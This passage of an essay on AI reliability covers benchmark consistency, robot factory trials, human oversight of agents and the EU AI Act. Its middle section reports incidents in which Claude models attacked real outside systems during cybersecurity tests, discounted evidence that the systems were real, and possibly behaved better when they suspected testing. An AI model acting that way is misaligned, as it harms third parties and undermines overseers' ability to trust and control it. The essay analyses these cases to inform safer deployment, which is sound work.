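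The link between accuracy and consistency is also weaker when different models do the same task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b had almost the same accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of them and the smaller on 56%. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have missed that difference.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also used published results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. A model counts as more robust the less its scores vary, so here too a model that fails consistently counts as robust. Across ToRR's datasets, the correlation between accuracy and robustness was 0.91. But on its financial questions, the most robust model, at 63%, was a small Llama model that answered only 4% correctly. Across the 14 models tested on those questions, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about −0.1, or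 0.6 without that model.

These results support the narrower claim that small changes in wording, spacing or temperature usually do little harm when a model has nearly mastered a simple task. A shop could reasonably rely on this for a step such as deciding whether a message asks for a refund. The experiments didn't include commercial models or tool use, and the changes never gave the model false information. When AgentPerturb did give models false information, general capability was only weakly linked to robustness.

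ARC-AGI-3 provides a different kind of evidence against the second premise. It is a set of turn-based puzzle environments without instructions, so an agent has to discover both the rules and the goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The model worked out the game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them.

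Unfamiliarity alone clearly doesn't make the strongest models fail. But an agent in ARC-AGI-3 starts with no instructions, so it has a strong reason to explore. An agent has much less reason to explore when a tool has a familiar name and a false description. A model can therefore learn a new game and still fail in AgentPerturb.

### How much success a job requires

The third premise can be true for one job and false for another, because jobs differ in how many failures are acceptable. It also depends on what people would have without the model. If a shop has no staff who speak Thai, an assistant that completes half of its Thai requests and passes the rest to an interpreter may be an improvement for Thai-speaking customers, even though it does much better in English.

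Some evidence comes from robots tested in factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for turning camera images and instructions into movement. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots from Apptronik picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in designated containers. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), one model managed the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

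The trial took place on working production lines, so it is good evidence that such a system can do useful work outside a laboratory. But it was a proof of concept, and *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, points out that Google DeepMind didn't disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran. The meaning of the 96% success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. If each bracket is an attempt and a container needs ten, about a third of the containers would have at least one mistake, compared with one in 25 if each full container is an attempt.

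The same model did less well on some other jobs. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 智东西, lists success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for moving a hanging mug to a table and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The older model's rates were 0%, 29% and 0%, so progress was fast. Still, the factory's 96% is weak evidence of how the robot would do in a kitchen.

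Even an object's height can affect how reliably a robot picks it up. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for the previous model, which succeeded 76.3% of the time when picking things up from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. Reaching the floor is physically harder, so the drop isn't purely a loss of robustness, but an employer who wants objects picked up from the floor still has to deal with the lower rate.

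In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on a simulated humanoid robot and changed its surroundings more deliberately. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten household and industrial tasks, and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes.

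A robot that failed 39 times in 100 couldn't work unsupervised in a factory, although the result is impressive for a model not built specifically for robots. The score covers only new scenes, so it doesn't show how many of the failures were due to the change of scene.

How well a language model can operate a robot also depends on how developers connect the two. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller trained for movement. A company may therefore gain more by giving the model a simpler part of the job than by waiting for a more robust model.

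### When an agent acts on the wrong system

The fourth premise concerns what happens after an error. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse. The agent may also repeat the error before anyone notices.

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the conduct misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no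 attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

Changed surroundings seem at first to be enough to explain what the models did. Their instructions described a different environment from the one they were in, much as an agent in AgentPerturb might receive notes containing a false fact. If the models simply believed those instructions, accurate information should have stopped them.

The UK AI Security Institute tested that idea after a separate incident in July, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target belonged to a real, unrelated person, but the attack rate didn't fall. When asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful.

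So the main cause in that scenario probably wasn't a false belief about the target or ignorance that the action would do harm. However, a model may be told that a target is real and not believe it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their better behaviour might come from better judgement, or partly from suspecting that they were being watched.

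The configuration error explains how the models in Anthropic's tests reached real systems, but not why they kept going after seeing evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic's judgement therefore seems right, at least for the four incidents it examined, and calling them a simple case of distribution shift would leave out the most important part.

These incidents also differ from most of the failures in the earlier tests because the models' skills held up in the new surroundings. A benchmark that scored only task completion might have counted some of these actions as successes. The incidents are evidence for the fourth premise more than for the second, and greater capability could make this kind of failure worse.

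These incidents show that telling an agent where it is running is a poor substitute for controlling what it can reach. The July test reportedly caused no harm, but an organisation can't rely on that outcome. The incidents don't show how often an ordinary customer's agent would do anything similar, because they all began with tasks about attacking computer systems, and the UK test ran with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off.

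### When a loss is tolerable

Syed and colleagues sort uses of agents into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure:

| Tier | Consequences | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Irreversible harm | Healthcare, critical infrastructure, legal systems |
| High | Significant but recoverable | Software deployment, personnel decisions, financial accounts |
| Moderate | Limited | Writing, research assistance, scheduling |
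| Low | Easy to verify | Finding information, drafts that a person reviews |

The tiers are a sensible starting point, but the researchers assigned them by judgement, and actions within one tier can differ greatly. When Claude deleted both American contacts after a translated request, it was working as a personal assistant, which seems to belong in the moderate tier, but nobody could undo the deletion. Classifying each tool separately would be safer. The assistant could then search contacts freely but would need confirmation before deleting one.

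An invented example shows why failures that go unnoticed deserve the most attention. After the renaming described in the first section, the stronger refund assistant completes 72 of 100 requests. Suppose it passes 24 of the other 28 to staff, at $4 each, and makes wrong payments that nobody notices on the remaining four, losing $50 on average. The failures cost $296, of which $200 comes from the four wrong payments.

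If an employee checks each of the 76 payments before it goes out, at 50 cents per check, and catches nine in ten of the wrong ones, the total falls to about $168, including the staff time for the payments they catch. The assistant is no more robust than before. The check is worthwhile as long as it costs less than about $2.18 per payment. A program that compares the payment with the price on the order would cost almost nothing, so this loss is fairly easy to contain.

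Checking takes much more work in a task like Pakzad's, where the reviewer may have to read the same laws and official pages as the agent. A change of language can also make checking harder. If the shop's staff read only English, they can check the amount of a Thai customer's refund but not whether the assistant understood the complaint. They are therefore less likely to catch the assistant's mistakes, which are also more likely when the language changes.

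The three products in that test also show how differently companies restrict agents already in use. GPT asked once for access to websites and offered to allow all relevant sites. Claude had no such option and asked 18 times over the two tasks. Muse asked for no permission at all. Claude's approach gives the user the most opportunities to stop a mistake, but Pakzad approved every request and compares such prompts to the cookie notices that people routinely click away. Syed and colleagues list such approval fatigue among the main difficulties of human oversight, along with excessive trust in automated systems.

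A reviewer is therefore most useful for a small number of consequential decisions, such as whether an agent should submit changes to a database that policymakers rely on. Opening a government web page hardly needs approval. The organization using the agent can check a sample of easily reversed actions afterwards, but a reviewer must check the others before the agent acts, with enough time and information to reject them.

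Narrowing the setting reduces the shift itself. The Mercedes robots handled metal brackets in an organised workplace, so they met little of the variety found in a household. This helps explain how a system can be useful in a factory even though it succeeds much less often on other tasks. But someone has to keep the setting narrow. If a supplier changes the shape of the brackets, the factory can no longer rely on the old success rate and has to test the robot again.

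Restrictions can also cause failures. Network limits kept Claude from accessing the World Bank's data file, so it worked from 2018 figures. Those limits may well be good protection against worse mistakes. Using the older figures was tolerable because Claude first stopped and asked for the missing page. Under the same limits, an agent that switched to older data without telling anyone would have produced a much less trustworthy result.

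### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act imposes legal duties that address some of these concerns, but only for systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. A shop's refund assistant would not normally be classified as high-risk.

The article requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise in its environment or from its interaction with people and other systems. Developers can meet this resilience requirement partly through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, developers must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs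 influence its later behaviour.

Developers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on how far accuracy may fall, which makes sense because the tolerable failure rate varies widely between jobs. It also means a developer could test only mild changes and report a reassuring result, unless technical standards or regulators specify which conditions to test.

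The 2024 text of the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most listed high-risk uses, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by European safety law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Enforcement of the separate rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, but Article 15 applies to high-risk systems and not to a language model as such. A company that builds a high-risk recruitment tool on someone else's model therefore has to show that the finished tool is robust, and the model's general benchmark scores won't be enough.
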